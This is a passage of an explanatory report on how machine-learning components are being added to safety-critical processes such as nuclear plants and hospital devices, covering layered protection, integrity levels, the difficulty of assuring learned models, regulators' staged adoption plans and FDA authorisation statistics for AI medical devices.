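# Which AI applications spread first in safety-critical processes, and how they are assured

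## Safety-critical processes, embedded AI and the meaning of assurance

A safety-critical process is an activity in which a failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Examples include running a nuclear reactor, flying an airliner and giving radiotherapy. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by the US National Academies, also lists traffic lights, water treatment and fire detection. Engineers have made some of these processes very safe. At the 2022 fatality risk for commercial jets, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

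Companies and hospitals are now adding machine learning to such processes. A machine-learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to example data, whereas a conventional program follows rules that somebody wrote. Embedded AI is a model that is one component of an existing process, alongside sensors, staff and procedures, rather than a stand-alone product such as a chatbot. Augmentation means adding AI to one step while the people and equipment around it stay in place. Which additions spread first and how anyone can know that they are safe both depend on how engineers protected the processes before AI arrived.

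### Protection without AI

Safety engineers judge a system's safety by how much risk it carries. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. A system counts as safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates, which varies with the setting. The National Academies point out, for example, that the tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military use.

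In a chemical reactor whose contents give off heat, a pump circulates cooling water around the vessel. If the flow stops, temperature and pressure rise until the vessel can burst. A hazard analysis is a systematic search for such sequences, including how often they could occur and what would keep a fault from causing an accident. Engineers use it to derive safety functions, the actions a system must perform to prevent or limit an accident, such as shutting off the reactor's feed when the temperature passes a set point. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces an international technical report word for word, formally defines each safety function in relation to a specific hazardous event.

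Plants rarely rely on one safeguard. They stack several, and layer of protection analysis is a simple way of adding up what the stack achieves. After the fire at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, a task group suggested it as a more consistent way of deciding how reliable each safeguard must be, according to HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*. The sum for the cooling pump might run as follows, with invented figures for the pump and the trip:

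- The pump fails once in ten years, a frequency of 0.1 a year.
- An alarm sounds, and the operator should start a standby pump. The British workplace regulator HSE (the Health and Safety Executive) takes one failure in ten as typical for an operator who must act, and one in a hundred as the best that exceptional care can achieve.
- If the operator does nothing, an automatic shutdown, known as a trip, cuts the reactor's feed. It fails one time in a hundred.

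Multiplying gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or one accident in ten thousand years. If that is still too often, the plant needs another layer or a better trip.

The multiplication holds only if the layers fail independently. An alarm and a trip that share a thermometer can fail together, and the true figure is then much worse. HSE therefore asks for physical separation and for different technologies in different protective systems. It also counts everything the safety function depends on, including the power supply and the operator, as part of the safety-related system.

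Integrity levels rate how far a layer can be trusted. The general standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). A protective system at SIL 1 may fail between one time in ten and one in a hundred when called upon. Each further level cuts the permitted failures tenfold, so SIL 4 allows between one in ten thousand and one in a hundred thousand. The National Academies suggest that traffic lights might need SIL 1 and an airliner's electronic flight controls SIL 4. Carmakers and aircraft makers use similar scales with other names.

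A higher level requires more evidence as well as a lower failure rate. Hardware wears out at random, and engineers can estimate the rate. But a design error produces the same failure every time the same conditions recur, until somebody changes the design. Engineers cannot determine the frequency of undiscovered design errors by examining a component. The standards therefore require evidence about the development work, such as complete requirements, reviews, and tests traceable to each requirement, and they require more of it as the consequences of failure become more serious.

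Equipment with no integrity level can still be used, but its owners can claim little risk reduction for it. According to the Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), HSE's research arm, owners of ordinary control systems in the process industries may not claim a dangerous failure rate below one in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of continuous running. When such a system serves as a protective layer, the risk reduction they claim must be less than a factor of ten.

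### One model, four roles

Now suppose the plant trains a neural network on the pump's vibration, temperature and motor current to score how close the pump is to failure. The plant can use that score in four ways.

The score can go to the maintenance planner, who decides when to replace the bearings. If the score is too high, the planner replaces a bearing unnecessarily; if it is too low, the plant is about as safe as it was before, because the alarm and the trip are still in place. The risk rises only if managers rely on the model and lengthen the interval between manual inspections. If the pump then fails every five years instead of every ten, the accident frequency doubles.

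The model can show the operator a recommendation, such as "keep running". The operator's response was one of the protective layers in the calculation, and a wrong recommendation affects that layer because people tend to accept a machine's output when they should question it, which is called automation bias. If the operator now fails to act one time in two instead of one in ten, the accident frequency rises fivefold, to once in 2,000 years, even though the model does not control any valves.

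An AI controller can adjust the speed of a reactor's cooling pump within limits, to save energy and reduce wear. Its errors can make the reactor overheat more often, and each time this happens it places a demand on the operator and the trip system. If nothing else changes, ten times as many demands means ten times as many accidents. But a conventional limiter can hold the speed above the minimum for safe cooling, and if every speed in the permitted range is safe, a wrong choice only reduces efficiency.

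Finally, the plant can let the model trip the pump and the reactor in place of the temperature switch. If the model then misses a failure, the last layer of protection fails. False alarms also matter because shutting down a healthy process has its own hazards. If the model misses one failure in twenty where the old trip missed one in a hundred, the accident frequency again rises fivefold. The plant would first have to show that the model's miss rate really is one in twenty.

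Two published scales help to sort these roles. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which a British safety consultancy wrote for the UK nuclear regulator, grades autonomy from information through advice and limited control to full autonomy. The Bureau of Indian Standards text grades usage by closeness to a safety function, from A (inside the safety-related system) to D (no effect on any safety function). Level B covers AI that engineers use only while developing a safety system. Applied to the pump, the scales give roughly this:

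| Role of the model | What a wrong output does | Autonomy, after Adelard | Usage level, after the Bureau of Indian Standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts wear | Mistimes a repair | Advice | C, or D with full separation |
| Advises the operator | Weakens the human layer | Advice | A2 inside a safety-related alarm system, otherwise C |
| Adjusts speed within limits | Places more demands on the trip | Limited control | C |
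| Trips the pump | Lets the accident proceed | Limited control | A1 |

A system's autonomy does not determine its safety role, so knowing whether it "only advises" or "acts by itself" is not enough to judge its risk. Speed control and the trip are equally autonomous, since each moves a simple actuator without human approval, but only the trip is itself a safety function.

How far existing standards help also depends on the usage level. The Bureau of Indian Standards text sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assure Class I with existing safety standards and Class II with additional methods, but no method was known for Class III when the text was published. Deep neural networks tend to fall into Class II or III. At levels A to C, there is no recognised way to achieve sufficient risk reduction with a Class III component. At level D, the ordinary rules are enough for any class,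 and the model may even continue learning in service. This is because the safety argument rests on non-interference, the claim that the component is separated so that its failure cannot impair any safety function. The usage level also matters in regulatory planning, where Adelard recommends trying out assurance methods on systems up to limited control before anyone attempts full autonomy.

### Why learned components are hard to assure

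Conventional assurance starts from a specification. Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues observe in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* that much of the specification for a learned component is implicit in the data. A plant's engineers can write "detect a failing pump", but what the network detects depends on which old recordings somebody labelled as failures. If every labelled case was a worn bearing, the network may have learned nothing about blocked inlets. Adelard adds that this gap is to be expected, because engineers who could state the right output for every input would probably write ordinary software instead.

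Testing cannot fill the gap, because it cannot cover every possible input. With ordinary software, engineers can often infer from the cases they tested how the software will behave in the cases in between, but a neural network's output can change abruptly between two inputs that look alike. The National Academies reproduce an example in which a change too small to see made an image classifier label a school bus as an ostrich.

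Rare failures make assurance harder. To show with 95% confidence that a trip misses fewer than one failure in a hundred, an engineer needs about 300 real failures without a miss. If each pump fails once in ten years, collecting that many takes 3,000 pump-years. The most critical systems are allowed only about one dangerous failure in a billion hours. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues contrast this with the 99% accuracy that counts as excellent for AI in general. The two figures measure different things, since accuracy is a share of inputs and many errors are harmless. Still, a model that is 99% accurate and gives one output a second makes 36 errors an hour, and something outside the model has to make nearly all of them harmless.

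A learned model that has gone wrong usually returns an ordinary-looking answer, whereas a broken sensor often reads zero or returns an error code. The National Academies note that existing methods have difficulty determining whether a new input resembles the training data, so a model's output may not show that it is a guess. Text generators produce fluent false statements, and a summary of plant logs may omit the reading that mattered, which Adelard considers substantially harder to spot than a wrong reading. Human supervision helps less than one would hope, because people can also mistake correct behaviour for a fault. In an example from the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a driver who cannot see black ice wonders why the automated car is going so slowly and takes over.

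The last difficulty is drift, a change in performance after deployment. In data drift, the network receives inputs unlike those it learned from, for example because fitters have replaced a vibration sensor with a new type that has a slightly different bias voltage. In concept drift, the right answer changes, for example when the plant runs its machines faster and a safety margin that was adequate last year no longer is. Retraining can repair either. But whereas a correction to ordinary software usually affects a part of the program that engineers can identify, retraining can alter a model's behaviour on any input, including those it used to handle correctly, so the testing has to begin again.

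Adelard concludes that, except in the simplest applications, an AI component cannot currently match the demonstrated reliability of conventional software. Any justification for using one must therefore rest mainly on the system around it, or on showing that the AI removes more risk than it adds. This is the consultants' judgement of current methods, but the standards give little reason to dispute it. Some safety standards forbid AI outright, and more detailed international guidance is still being prepared. The comment period on a committee draft of one part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed only in April 2026.

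### Checking, watching and justifying

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that it does what its users need in real use. For the pump, engineers might verify that the network flags 95% of the worn bearings in a set of recordings it was not trained on. The network can pass that test and still fail validation if pumps at this plant mostly fail from blocked inlets, or if the night shift has no time to read the display.

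Monitoring takes place after installation. A runtime monitor checks the model's inputs, outputs or behaviour during use and signals when they cannot be trusted. At longer intervals, staff can compare the model's predictions with what the fitters found when they opened the pump.

Assurance is all the work done to justify confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It draws on hazard analysis, verification, validation and monitoring, and engineers often set out the result as a structured argument called a safety case. The stated use matters because evidence that justifies using the network as a maintenance aid does not justify using it as a trip, even if its parameters are unchanged.

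### Authorised, bought, installed, used

Similarly, a measure of how far a technology has spread must specify whether it counts authorisation, purchase, installation or routine use, because these counts are not interchangeable. A regulator authorises a product when it permits sale or use for a given purpose. An organisation purchases the product, then installs it by connecting it to live data and equipment. Routine use begins when staff rely on it, or let it act, in ordinary work. Suppose a regulator authorises one pump-monitoring product, forty plants buy it, twenty-five connect it, and at ten of them the operators look at it on every shift.

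When a plant builds its own model instead of buying one, the model may not appear in any product register. The plant's owner accepts the system into service, with independent review in some organisations and the regulator's involvement in others. Adoption is a single decision of this kind to use a technology, while diffusion is the technology's spread across many organisations. A long list of authorised products is weak evidence of diffusion.

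Theories of diffusion give reasons to expect some AI applications to spread before others. Registers show what regulators have authorised, and surveys show what organisations report buying or using. Accounts of individual deployments establish that a system ran at a named site and in what role, but they often come from the seller or owner, who chooses what to publish.

Verification can establish whether a component met its specification before use. Studies of protective architecture can establish whether the surrounding equipment keeps a wrong output from causing harm. Controlled trials compare the same work with and without the AI, so they can show whether it changed the outcome. Operating statistics such as crashes per million miles measure how often harm occurs in service, but they can be compared only when conditions are similar. Monitoring shows whether performance has held up since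 installation. An accident investigation can trace how one failure got past every layer of protection, but it cannot show how often such failures happen, because it does not cover uneventful operation.

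## Why advisory and low-consequence uses are expected to spread first

Of the pump model's four roles, an error would do the least harm in maintenance prediction and the most in the trip. Regulators and their advisers expect plants to adopt AI in roughly that order. They could be right about the order even if harm isn't the reason for it. Plant owners may avoid the dangerous uses because an error could kill somebody. But they may also just put AI where the records are already digital and a familiar supplier can add it, or where it saves money and needs little approval. These three explanations lead to the same predictions for many uses, so the uses where the predictions differ are the most helpful for telling them apart.

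### The consequence of error

The first explanation comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from product development, and both from adoption and diffusion. New methods can arrive quickly, but diffusion depends on how fast organisations change, and Narayanan and Kapoor claim that it is even slower in safety-critical areas.

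Their main evidence is a list of about 50 applications that predict people's behaviour or outcomes, such as criminal risk or child maltreatment, to inform decisions about them. Most use regression, a decades-old statistical technique, with a small set of hand-picked variables. They found few more complex machine-learning methods and no transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They conclude that diffusion in these fields lags decades behind innovation.

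"AI as Normal Technology" gives safety as a major reason that AI spreads slowly in high-consequence uses. The more complex a model is, the harder it is for testers to anticipate every condition it will meet. The paper cites a hospital sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases despite good results in internal tests. Regulation often enforces caution. Learning is also slow, because developers need field experience to improve a product but cannot expand its use until it is safe enough. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades to go through this loop, while AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, did so in hours.

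Besides danger, the need to reorganize work can slow the spread of a new technology. Electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and their workers' jobs around it.

The list of 50 applications is weaker evidence about power stations than it looks, because it includes uses such as setting insurance premiums, which pose no physical danger. Regression may also have remained in use because complex models add little accuracy when each person's record is a short row of numbers. In that case, safety would not explain the lag. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for more empirical work on it. Their claim is about how fast applications spread, and it implies an order only if the delay grows with the harm an error could do. On that assumption, advice should spread before control,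 and control before protection, even where the data and the savings are equally good.

### Data, installed base and payback

A model needs digital records to learn from, usually with labels. At a workshop in September 2026, Basia Sall, chief data officer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), said that AI "is not going to work if we don't have the data", according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. A supplier whose software already runs at a plant also has an advantage because it can add a model to that software, while a newcomer has to get through purchasing and security checks and connect to live data.

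One recent product had both advantages. In August 2026, the software company Atomic Canyon (2026) announced that its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant was available to nuclear plants across North America. Staff ask questions in plain language and get answers that cite source documents. The assistant also searches the operating-experience records of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body whose members run the plants. The company could therefore start with records the industry had already collected and members who already used them.

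According to the payback explanation, AI spreads first where it saves the most for the least approval. In Nuclear Engineering International's *Working smarter in nuclear*, Brad Fox, a founder of the nuclear software company Nuclearn, says early designers imagined plants with 300 or 400 staff, but many sites now have 700 to 800 or more per reactor. He attributes the excess to documentation, compliance and procedure writing. Fox sells software for that kind of work, so he has a commercial interest in saying so. Savings need not mean fewer staff. Atomic Canyon's founder, Trey Lauderdale, presented his product as a way for workers to do more, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026).

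AI can save a lot of time even on documents that matter for safety. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* reports that a US Department of Energy team used AI to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day, a task that usually takes people four to six weeks. The comparison is the department's own and covers a single test case. An error in a safety analysis could affect how engineers build or run a reactor, so AI should reach such documents late if consequence decides the order of adoption, but early if time savings do.

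There is some sign of the latter. Jackson Harter, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, says AI speeds up his team's drafting of regulatory and safety documents, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026). He estimates that it gets them 70 to 90% of the way, and an expert then has to examine the result. A supporter of the consequence explanation could fairly reply that the expert's review makes errors tolerable. But that changes the claim, because the order of adoption would then depend on the harm that remains after checking, and so on how good the checking is.

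The need for approval makes the explanations harder to tell apart, because the extra evidence that regulators demand for dangerous uses raises the cost of those uses and lowers their payback. Both explanations then predict the same order of adoption. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* lists safety culture, data, business value and regulatory readiness as influences on deployment, which is compatible with all three explanations.

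### The nuclear route map

The most detailed plan for a cautious order is Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which the consultancy wrote in March 2026 for the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Its risk ratings apply to AI in the control and instrumentation systems of nuclear plants. The first rating follows autonomy: the risk is low for systems that inform or advise, medium for limited control and high for full autonomy. The second combines the effect of a failure on safety functions with how easily somebody or something would detect it:

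| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable failure | Low | Low | Medium |
| Undetectable failure | Low | Medium | High |

A failure is detectable if conventional monitors catch it easily or if it would be obvious to anyone overseeing the system. Undetectable failures include plausible but wrong answers, which may go unnoticed until they start to harm other plant systems. Adelard leaves the frequency of failure out of the table because engineers can hardly estimate how often a model will meet inputs unlike its training data. The ratings therefore compare deployments but do not give an absolute level of risk, so they cannot replace a calculation like the one for the cooling pump.

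Adelard then describes four categories of deployment and recommends starting with the simpler and less critical systems:

- Systems with minimal safety risk, because they perform no safety function and cannot interfere with one. The examples are maintenance prediction, tools that draw an operator's attention to particular alarms, and chat assistants for operators or designers.
- Safety-related systems that the surrounding equipment can keep within acceptable bounds. One example is limited control with hard limits on the output. Another is an AI trip with a conventional system or an operator as backup.
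- Safety-related systems that are difficult to bound but whose failures are tolerable, for instance because the plant has a safe state to fall back on. Here a simple set of rules might check, and if necessary veto, the decisions of a neural network.
- Safety-critical systems under tight constraints, which an owner would have to justify by showing that the AI removes enough risk to be worth its own. Adelard names no example systems, but suggests restrictions such as a ban on full autonomy without effective human supervision.

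The timetable has three overlapping phases. Phase 1 lasts one to two years and covers identifying gaps in knowledge and starting research. In Phase 2, from years one to five, regulators would accept the first systems with AI components for uses that need only low integrity. Phase 3, from years three to ten, would bring more critical systems, including AI in control rooms. Adelard judges that the nuclear industry is still early in Phase 1 and says the pace will depend on the industry's appetite and the speed of research. It also lists possible obstacles, such as accidents that erode confidence, a shortage of experts and the cost of assuring AI compared with conventional equipment.

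### How other regulators sort the same uses

Adelard built on a simpler scheme by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC). Their *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) divides AI uses into four regions according to whether a failure could significantly affect safety or security, and whether the AI assists a human decision or largely replaces it.

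Regions one and two cover uses whose failure has little or no direct effect, with more autonomy in region two. In region three, a failure could be serious, but people have time to verify the output before acting on it. The regulators' examples are the design and maintenance of safety systems. In region four, which includes AI-optimised control and protection algorithms, a failure could be serious and people may not be able to check the output in time, so either the AI must work properly or something more robust must contain its failures. Region one may get the most flexibility, although the paper is explicitly neither requirements nor guidance.

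The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI by how it divides work with people. At Level 1 the system assists a person, at Level 2 the person and system work as a team, and at Level 3 the system decides and acts largely by itself. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only the first two levels, which resembles Adelard's advice to leave full autonomy until later. But the levels do not account for how much harm a failure could do. The three nuclear regulators consider that harm and the time available for checking, and Adelard adds whether anyone would notice the failure.

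Applied to four uses, the nuclear schemes give roughly the following results. The categories come from Adelard's own examples, except in the last row.

| Use | Risk by autonomy | Risk by impact and detectability | Category in Adelard | Region in CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance prediction | Low | Low for ordinary equipment, up to high for safety equipment | Minimal risk | One, or three for safety equipment |
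| Alarm prioritisation | Low | Low to high, depending on the alarms | Minimal risk | One or three |
| Document assistant | Low | Low to high, depending on the question | Minimal risk | One or three |
| AI trip with conventional backup | Medium | Low to medium | Bounded by other equipment | Four |
| AI trip without backup | Medium | High | Safety-critical | Four |

The trip has two rows, one with a backup and one without, because the backup matters more than the trip's autonomy. A false trip is obvious because it shuts the plant down. A missed trip gives no such sign, and its effect on safety is minor if there is a good backup, but without one nothing else stops the accident.

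The two ratings can differ for the three advisory uses. A document assistant's error is harmless if it gives the wrong date for a training course, but could be serious and hard to spot if it misstates a temperature limit in an emergency procedure. In the second case, the assistant would rate higher than an AI trip with a sound backup.

### How advice can be high-risk

Adelard likewise says that a system that only informs or advises can pose a high risk if it misleads operators about critical decisions. The harm can also be indirect. In an example from the three regulators, an AI system that is not connected to the reactor analyses maintenance records for a nuclear plant's turbine and identifies work that the plant could skip. With less maintenance, the turbine shuts down unexpectedly more often. Each shutdown can force the reactor to trip, so the reactor's protection systems face more demands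 than they should.

Mistakes in advice also tend to go unnoticed for longer. A wrong pump speed shows up on a flow meter within seconds, whereas a wrong figure in a summary can stay in a work plan for weeks. In its companion report, Adelard considers a tool that only retrieves documents fairly easy to justify and one that summarises them much harder. Whether an operator catches the mistake depends on time, experience and knowledge, but the owner may have bought the tool to increase throughput or employ less skilled staff.

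Operators find it hard to judge how far to rely on a tool, and may trust it too much or too little. After seeing it succeed on easy cases, they may trust it on hard ones, or keep trusting it after drift has made it worse. If it raises too many false alarms, they may ignore a real alarm. Over time, staff may lose the skills needed to notice an error.

A low-risk tool can also move into a riskier job. The regulators describe a vision system that watches for fire in an auxiliary building with no safety role. A plant might be tempted to reuse it in a room full of safety equipment, where different conditions could change its performance and a missed fire would matter more. They also warn that using the same AI system at several reactors could cause the same fault at all of them. This concern is greatest for the tools that spread first, because they are used at the most sites.

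The prediction that advisory uses will spread first is therefore separate from the prediction that low-consequence uses will. If the severity of the consequences determines the order, advice on non-safety equipment should spread before advice that operators act on in an emergency.

### A plan is not an observation

The route map describes an order in which regulators could sensibly accept AI, not how widely plants were using it. Adelard recommends surveying nuclear operators and suppliers about the uses they want, which suggests that these were not yet well known. In 2024 the three regulators reported limited experience of AI in nuclear safety and security applications, but much research on possible uses.

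The expectation could also be self-fulfilling. If regulators follow the route map, low-consequence uses will come first because regulators allow them first. Later adoption figures would then show that the rule worked, but not that plant owners fear errors, or that data and savings matter less.

Atomic Canyon's assistant performs no safety function, draws on existing digital records, and promises to save search time. Any of these could explain its early adoption, so this single case does little to show which matters. The evidence of use is also thin. It comes from the seller's announcement that the tool is available, which names one user, Constellation Energy, with 26 reactors, and gives no figure for how often staff consult the tool.

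### The cost of caution and the pace of AI

A more basic objection to this cautious order is that, while an owner waits for better evidence, people can be hurt or killed in accidents the AI system would have prevented. Nuclear safety practice allows for this argument. UK operators have to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and Adelard relies on this requirement when it allows for AI that removes more risk than it adds. The three regulators give the example of a glove box, a sealed enclosure in which workers handle hazardous material through built-in gloves. Letting AI do the work spares them radiation, and that benefit may far outweigh a negligible risk that the AI damages the enclosure.

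It is hard to estimate both how many injuries AI would prevent and how many it would cause. Suppose a process injures two workers a year, and AI would prevent one and a half of those injuries but add somewhere between 0.1 and three of its own. Adopting AI could then mean anything from 1.4 fewer injuries a year to 1.5 more. The regulators note that no method exists to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail within a system, so an owner may be unable to tell which case applies. Physical limits can lower the upper figure even if the model is no better understood. The objection is therefore strongest for uses like the glove box, where the benefit is direct and the possible damage is bounded. Such uses could reasonably come early even when they are highly autonomous.

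Fast progress in general AI may shorten the lag. Developers once needed years to build a system for a specialised task, but a general language model can now do part of the work with little adaptation. Diablo Canyon in California was the first US nuclear plant to use generative AI, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*, and a tool of this kind is now offered to the whole North American fleet. For document search, at least, the lag looks more like years than decades. Some officials expect much more. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *L'AIEA envisage d'accroître l'efficacité des centrales avec l'IA* reports that Rian Bahran of the US Department of Energy has suggested AI could reduce the human share of managing and running a plant to 5%, though this figure is an ambition rather than a measurement.

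Narayanan and Kapoor reply that their argument holds however fast the methods improve, because products still have to go through a slow cycle of use and correction. This is convincing where assurance depends on rare events, because the 3,000 pump-years of experience needed to test a trip accumulate no faster with a better model. It is less convincing for paperwork, which an expert can check the same afternoon. Simulation and AI-written test cases may shorten other parts of the process, though someone has to establish that they represent the real plant. FedScoop's *NRC report pushes nuclear sector on monitoring and boundaries for AI use* quotes the nuclear regulators as calling the pace of AI "somewhat antithetical" to their industry's slow and methodical way of making changes. Faster progress may therefore widen the gap between advisory and protective uses before closing it.

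### Predictions to check

AI trips may spread late because an error could kill people, because labelled examples of real emergencies are scarce, or because a temperature switch already does the job cheaply. Late adoption would therefore not show which explanation is right. The cases below are more useful for telling these explanations apart, if the evidence measures routine use and not just authorisation.

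| Case | If consequence matters most | If data and installed base matter most | If payback matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that helps to read hospital scans | Later than AI for hospital paperwork | Early, because the images are digital and have written findings | Early only where it saves staff time or earns money |
| AI that drafts safety documents | Later than AI for ordinary paperwork | Early where past documents are digital | Early |
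| Cars without a driver | Among the last uses to spread | After fleets have recorded a great deal of driving | Early where drivers' wages are a large cost |
| Two equally dangerous uses, one with good digital records | Both at about the same time | The one with good records first | The one that saves more first |
| Approval becomes cheaper but the hazard stays the same | Little change | Little change | Faster adoption |

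## Registers and surveys of AI in hospitals

Medicine has the best counts of AI of any safety-critical field. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised, and the American Hospital Association surveys hospitals about the predictive models they use. The survey comes closer than the list to measuring what is installed. Together they allow a first test of whether the order in which AI spreads is best explained by the consequence of error, by data and installed base, or by payback.

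### Thirty years of authorisations

*Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) covers all 1,430 entries on the FDA's list with a final decision between September 1995 and December 2025. It classifies each device by the specialty of the FDA panel responsible for it and compares four periods. The panel is an administrative label, so a stroke alert can count as radiology even if emergency doctors act on it.

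| Period | Authorisations | Average per year | Radiology's share | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2015 | 42 | 2 | 35.7% | 0.18 |
| 2016–2019 | 190 | 48 | 62.1% | 0.43 |
| 2020–2022 | 406 | 135 | 85.5% | 0.74 |
| 2023–2025 | 792 | 264 | 77.5% | 0.61 |

The concentration index is the sum of the squares of the specialties' shares, so it would be 1 if every device belonged to one specialty. It fell significantly in the last period, which Lee and Youn interpret as measurable diversification. But radiology accounts for 0.60 of the final 0.61 (0.775 squared), so the fall in the index almost entirely reflects the fall in radiology's share.

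Authorisations in other specialties rose between the last two periods, from 6 to 45 in neurology, from 4 to 19 in gastroenterology and urology, and from 3 to 18 in anaesthesiology. None of these specialties had a statistically significant rise across all four periods. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed the list to June 2026 and looked at what the newer devices do. The largest group of neurology devices guides surgeons or surgical robots, and most gastroenterology devices point out polyps during a colonoscopy.

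Radiology's lead has barely narrowed. Its authorisations rose from 347 in 2020–2022 to 614 in 2023–2025, and Alshahrani found that it accounts for 76.8% of authorisations since 2023, close to its 75.4% share of all earlier ones. The recent fall in its share therefore looks like a return from an unusual peak. Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, also saw no sustained decline in the yearly figures. They note that no device came under a psychiatry panel, although some psychiatric tools may have gone through other panels.

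Start-ups obtained 262 of the authorisations outside radiology, or 78%. Lee and Youn classified 474 of the 576 manufacturers as start-ups, and these obtained 928 of the 1,430 authorisations overall. Large established companies obtained 385. Radiology accounted for 93% of the large companies' authorisations and 72% of the start-ups'. After adjustment for period, the odds that an authorisation fell outside radiology were about five times as high for a start-up as for a large established company. This estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 2 to 13 after allowing for companies that appear many times. It also depends on Lee and Youn's classification of the smaller manufacturers, which was based partly on founding year and name.

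The gap between start-ups and established companies did not widen significantly over time. Lee and Youn suggest that the recent diversification may come more from the growing number of start-ups than from a change in what they do. They also suggest, but did not test, that the gap exists because companies that sell scanners gain from AI that makes their scanners more attractive, while start-ups have no scanner business to protect.

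### Why published totals differ

The latest total is 1,614 authorisations, from the list the FDA updated on 4 September 2026. Alshahrani estimates that yearly authorisations grew by about 35% a year from 2016 to 2025. The first half of 2026 had 181, compared with 176 in the first half of 2025, but the 2026 figure will probably rise.

Much lower totals still circulate because the FDA updates the list irregularly. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,247 devices in July 2025. According to the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*, a device whose decision summary was unpublished when staff collected the data is also left for a later update. Counts for past years can therefore change. Lee and Youn counted 331 authorisations for 2025, while Alshahrani, using a later copy of the list, counted 335.

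Counting products instead of authorisations lowers the total by about a quarter, from 1,614 entries to 1,195 distinct devices in Alshahrani's grouping. A product can have several entries because a new version can need a new authorisation. The software company Aidoc has 35 entries but only six product names, mostly because it obtained separate clearances for different findings.

Counts of manufacturers vary even more. Lee and Youn counted 576 companies, whereas Golshani and Joseph counted 740 in a list of 1,430 authorisations because they treated every company name as a separate company. All these totals miss some devices, since the FDA finds AI mainly by searching public summaries and device classifications for AI-related terms, and a product described without those terms may not appear.

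### The 510(k) route

About 96% of the 1,614 authorisations went through the US 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. Only 40 went through the De Novo route, which creates a new category for a new type of device with low to moderate risk and no predicate. Another 21 were premarket approvals, which are required for high-risk devices and for which the manufacturer must provide evidence of safety and effectiveness.

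This favours small additions to existing products. A company that sells a CT scanner can add a neural network that removes noise from the images and name its earlier scanner as the predicate, but a company whose AI does something no authorised device does must first define a new category. Alshahrani found that 399 entries, about a quarter, come under categories for scanners and other imaging equipment. Seven large manufacturers hold 72% of those 399 entries.

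Many similar products can also follow once the FDA creates a new device category. In 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for software that alerts stroke teams when a CT scan suggests a blocked large artery in the brain. By mid-2026, 27 manufacturers had received another 85 clearances in the same category. Radiology has more potential predicates (earlier devices to which a new one can claim equivalence) than any other specialty. This may be why only 1.5% of its authorisations took the De Novo or premarket approval route, compared with 11.2% in other specialties.

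The 96% figure is weaker evidence of caution than it may appear, because the 510(k) route is the normal one for moderate-risk devices, with or without AI. A device can also be found equivalent without being tested in ordinary clinical work. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, a systematic review, examined the public documents for 717 radiology devices authorised up to June 2024. Only 5% had been tested prospectively, meaning that researchers planned the test before collecting the data, and 8% had been tested with a human user.

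Even so, the route is burdensome enough for manufacturers that petitioners asked the FDA in October 2025 to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) under certain conditions. The request included triage tools and software that detects or diagnoses disease. The agency refused in April 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale among the agency's reasons. The FDA also rejected the argument that an earlier clearance proves a manufacturer competent to develop later devices, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

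### What the devices do and how much authority they have

Most devices on the list help with a narrow step in the work. A team at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute and Harvard Medical School sorted 736 distinct devices, authorised up to December 2024, by function. Carey reports in *New taxonomy clarifies function and data inputs of AI medical devices* that 86% analysed data, while the rest helped to produce it, for instance by enhancing an image. Of the devices that analysed data, 65% measured something or outlined a structure, such as an organ whose volume the doctor wants to know. Another 13% did triage, flagging urgent cases for early review. Detection, diagnosis and the combination of the two each accounted for less than 8%.

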